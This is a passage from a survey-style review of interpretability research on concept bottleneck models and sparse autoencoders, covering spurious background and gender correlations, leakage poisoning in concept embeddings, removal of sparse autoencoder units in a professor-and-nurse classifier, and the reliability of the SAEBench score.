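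This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. Each species had its own background, so a network could still memorize which ten backgrounds go with red bills. The concept errors suggest something like this happened, since they were only about 3% on the original photographs. With 112 concepts, a 7% error rate means about eight wrong concepts per bird.

On the original photographs, joint training beat independent training by about four points, but this lead disappeared when the backgrounds changed. Some of the extra information that joint training uses may therefore have come from the background.

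The test also suits concept models well, because shuffling changes only the background and leaves the link between a bird's attributes and its species the same. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

If a new background or a poor photograph misleads the concept predictor, a person can correct the concepts. Once they have corrected every concept in an ordinary CBM, the label predictor receives the same numbers however bad the photograph is.

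With concept embeddings, the vector that a correction selects still comes from the photograph, so anything unusual about the photograph can affect it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) call this problem leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They added noise to the test images by setting random pixel values to their maximum or minimum. With every concept corrected, the embedding model was significantly less accurate on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones, while the ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both.

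Their alternative, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i$, which is the same for every image, and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x).$$

$H(\hat{p}_i)$ measures the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 (certain) to 1 (a probability of 50%). If the model gives "red bill" a probability of 99%, $H$ is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part. At 60%, $H$ is 0.97 and the model keeps only 3%. The idea is that models tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, where leaked information does harm.

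On clean bird photographs, with labels for only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, about the same as the embedding model (74.4%) and well ahead of the ordinary CBM (56.5%). With 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM was only 29.7% accurate and the embedding model only 24.1%. MixCEM's advantage was larger after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts labelled, its accuracy was up to about 48% higher than the embedding model's.

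A spurious correlation is harder to catch this way than noise, because it can make a model confident. If a cuckoo stands in front of a robin's usual background, the model may be sure of the robin's attributes and keep nearly all of the image-dependent part. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the models on Koh and colleagues' shuffled backgrounds. MixCEM did worse than ordinary and probabilistic CBMs when all the concepts were labelled and no corrections were made, but it did better than every other model when only some of the concepts were labelled.

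They suggest that fixed concept representations help because they can't pass information about the background to the label predictor. This can't be the whole explanation, because a CBM with extra unlabelled units, which could have passed on that information, also beat MixCEM when all the concepts had labels.

### Gender in pictures of everyday activities

Readable concept names don't keep out spurious correlations, such as those with a person's gender, when the concept scores are dense. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize 200 activities, such as frying and pedaling, in 20,792 pictures of people. A language model proposed the concepts, and CLIP scored each picture for each concept. Most of the concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle" and "beach", that don't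 refer to gender.

The researchers measured bias amplification, which is how much easier it is to guess gender from the model's labels than from the true ones. Suppose women appear in 60% of the cooking pictures. If the model also tends to label women as cooking when they are doing something else, its labels are more closely tied to gender than the true labels are. To allow for ordinary mistakes, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's, and then compared the two.

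The table also shows the effect of adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict gender from the model's output and penalizes the model when the prediction is correct. "Top-$k$" means the model keeps only the $k$ highest concept scores for each picture.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy after debiasing | Bias amplification after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
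| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-$k$ concepts | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Using concepts with sparse weights reduced bias amplification by only half a percentage point. Debiasing reduced it by more than that for every model, including the one without concepts, but unlike top-$k$ selection, it requires gender labels.

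One picture of frying shows how the unwanted information can get through. The prediction used 332 concepts, and the strongest included "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". The 307 weakest concepts together contributed about as much as the top eight. Keeping only the top 25 changed the prediction from "frying" to "cooking", so a person who read only those would have missed information that affected the answer.

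Tong and colleagues then tried to remove the concepts related to gender. They looked for these by training the model to predict gender and picking out the concepts with the largest weights. The top concepts for men included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat", and those for women included "a blouse" and "a nurse", but also "a mixer" and "a goal". A reviewer would probably catch the necktie but has no obvious reason to suspect clay. The association might come from the activities in these pictures or from CLIP's scores for "clay", and a reviewer can't tell which from the name.

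The researchers also had a language model rate how closely each of the 1,976 concepts was related to gender, and deleted the 46 it rated highest. Retraining without the biased concepts didn't reduce bias amplification, because the retrained model used other concepts that carried the same information. Setting the concepts to 0 without retraining reduced bias amplification by 0.3 percentage points for the concepts the language model picked and by 0.5 points for the top 50 concepts from the gender predictor. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

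Feature lists can have the same problem. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's patient data, 70 codes stood in for the deleted gender record. Deleting one proxy doesn't help much if the remaining features can replace it.

### Concepts that occur together

A model can also learn to detect one concept by relying on another that often appears with it. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained on pictures from Switzerland, where cows often stand in front of mountains. The network may learn to use mountains as evidence for "cow", and then miss cows on flat land.

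They start with a method that splits unlabelled data into separate underlying variables, ideally one for cows and another for mountains. A small number of labelled examples then show which variable belongs to which concept. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the variables, with a penalty that favors using only one. They then choose the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the largest total weight:

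$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert \hat{\beta}_i^{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

where $\hat{\beta}_i^{j}$ is the weight of variable $j$ in the regression for concept $i$. Suppose the weights are as follows (invented numbers).

| Concept | Weight on variable 1 | Weight on variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mountain | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If each concept took its largest weight, both would get variable 1. Matching cow with variable 1 and mountain with variable 2 gives a total weight of 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the reverse, so the method uses the first matching. "Cow" then depends only on variable 1, and mountains can't affect it if the variables really are separate.

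The researchers prove that, given enough labels, the matching is probably correct if the correlations between variables are below about 0.07. That is far weaker than the correlation one would expect between cows and mountains in Switzerland. But the method also worked in simulations with much stronger correlations, ranging up to 0.99. On computer-generated pictures of objects, 100 labelled examples were enough for a nearly perfect matching.

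A method can find the right variable without measuring the concept well. In one of the experiments on these pictures, the linear version made no matching errors with 1,000 labels but explained only 43% of the variation in the true values. The guarantee also assumes the first step separated the variables correctly, and a person can't read how the network computes them. Fokkema and colleagues tested the matching but didn't measure whether a CBM built on it makes fewer errors when the correlations change.

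### Removing sparse autoencoder units

All these methods need someone to name the concepts first. *Discover and Cure* (2023) also starts from a large bank of named concepts that might be spurious, such as kinds of background, so it can't find a correlation that nobody thought to include. An SAE doesn't need concepts to be named in advance, but concepts discovered without labels can reproduce biases in the data. Sinha and Zhang describe a model of dashboard-camera pictures whose concepts mostly captured the background and ignored red lights.

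In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE units to find and remove a spurious signal. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so gender predicted the answer perfectly, and the labels did not show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

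In a procedure they called SHIFT, they estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each SAE unit to 0, and found 67 units with a substantial effect. For each of these, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which words the language model became more or less likely to produce without it. They judged 55 of the units irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted female-associated language, and set all 55 to 0.

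The table shows results in percent on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (ideally 50%). The last column shows accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
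| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 units removed after human review | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 units removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 ordinary network units removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Human review worked at least as well as using gender labels to choose the units, and the retrained classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers didn't complete a human review of ordinary network units because they could interpret almost none of them.

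Retraining didn't bring the gender signal back here, but it did in the activity pictures. One likely reason is that Marks and colleagues switched off 55 of the 67 units that mattered most, while Tong and colleagues removed about 50 of nearly 2,000 concepts and left many others that could carry the same information.

This is strong evidence that people can use SAE units to remove a spurious signal, but the signal was easy to recognize. Marks and colleagues judged the units themselves after designing the task around gender, and biographies are full of words such as "she" and "his". A unit for hydroxyzine, by contrast, would look relevant to anxiety, so a reviewer would have the same difficulty as with the list. The SAEs also failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and people can't review what the units leave out.

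### An unreliable benchmark

Human review is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into an automatic test in *SAEBench*. They train a classifier on biased data, set to 0 the SAE units most closely associated with the spurious attribute, and measure how much accuracy on the intended task improves. A score of 1 means removing the units eliminates all the bias. The test covers only signals for which researchers already have labels.

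Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, usually by removing 20 units from each. Most designs did worse as their dictionaries grew, possibly because a larger dictionary spreads gender across more units, so removing 20 leaves more of it behind. Removing more units didn't reverse the trend. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size and had the best scores on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

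Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, helped develop the test and later checked its reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 500 units removed, the average score was 0.351, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.086 for the difference to be reliable. With ten units removed, the average was 0.174 and the required difference was 0.031.

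Averaging over more runs can remove noise, but Chanin also found that the score can be higher for worse SAEs. With 500 units removed, the score fell as the SAEs trained. With ten removed, it fell during training for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Among SAEs he trained on artificial data with known features, those that recovered the features better tended to score lower when the test removed many units.

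Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use the score to evaluate SAEs. This undermines SAEBench's ranking of designs more than it undermines the result on professors and nurses, because Marks and colleagues measured that result directly as accuracy on balanced data. The score is still in use. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports it as evidence for a new way to train SAEs, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) used it three months after Chanin's audit.

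### A unit for hands

An SAE unit can represent its concept correctly and still reveal a spurious link. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained an SAE on Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects in pictures from text descriptions. They looked at the 64 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. One unit that responded to hands was often active when the network predicted a knife or a cell phone, in some cases when the object was unclear or absent.

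The network may therefore be using hands as evidence for things that people hold. The finding rests on examples, with no count of how often the error occurs. Setting the unit to 0 would be a good test. If hands cause the errors, the network should predict a knife less often when there isn't one. It might also miss some real knives, since a hand is often useful evidence for a partly hidden knife.

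### Comparing readable and dense definitions directly

The professor-and-nurse experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. Worst-group accuracy was 76.0% after people reviewed and removed SAE units, and 67.7% for the concept bottleneck, which limited the classifier to a set of concepts. But the two methods differ in more than their concept definitions, and both define their concepts with a neural network.

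None of these experiments gives the same reviewers the same task and the same concepts in both readable and dense form. Patient records could allow this comparison, but the bird and activity images can't, because a short list of pixels can't define a visual concept. Researchers could define "anxiety" as a list of codes, as a neural network and as a group of SAE units, and plant the same spurious signal in each, such as a drug that identifies one hospital. Each clinician would review one version, with equal time and the same information about how the hospitals prescribe.

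The researchers could then measure how many clinicians find the planted signal, how many legitimate features the clinicians remove by mistake, and how accurate the repaired models are at a hospital that prescribes differently. They would also need to test the models without any review, since a short list might do better at the new hospital just because it uses fewer codes.
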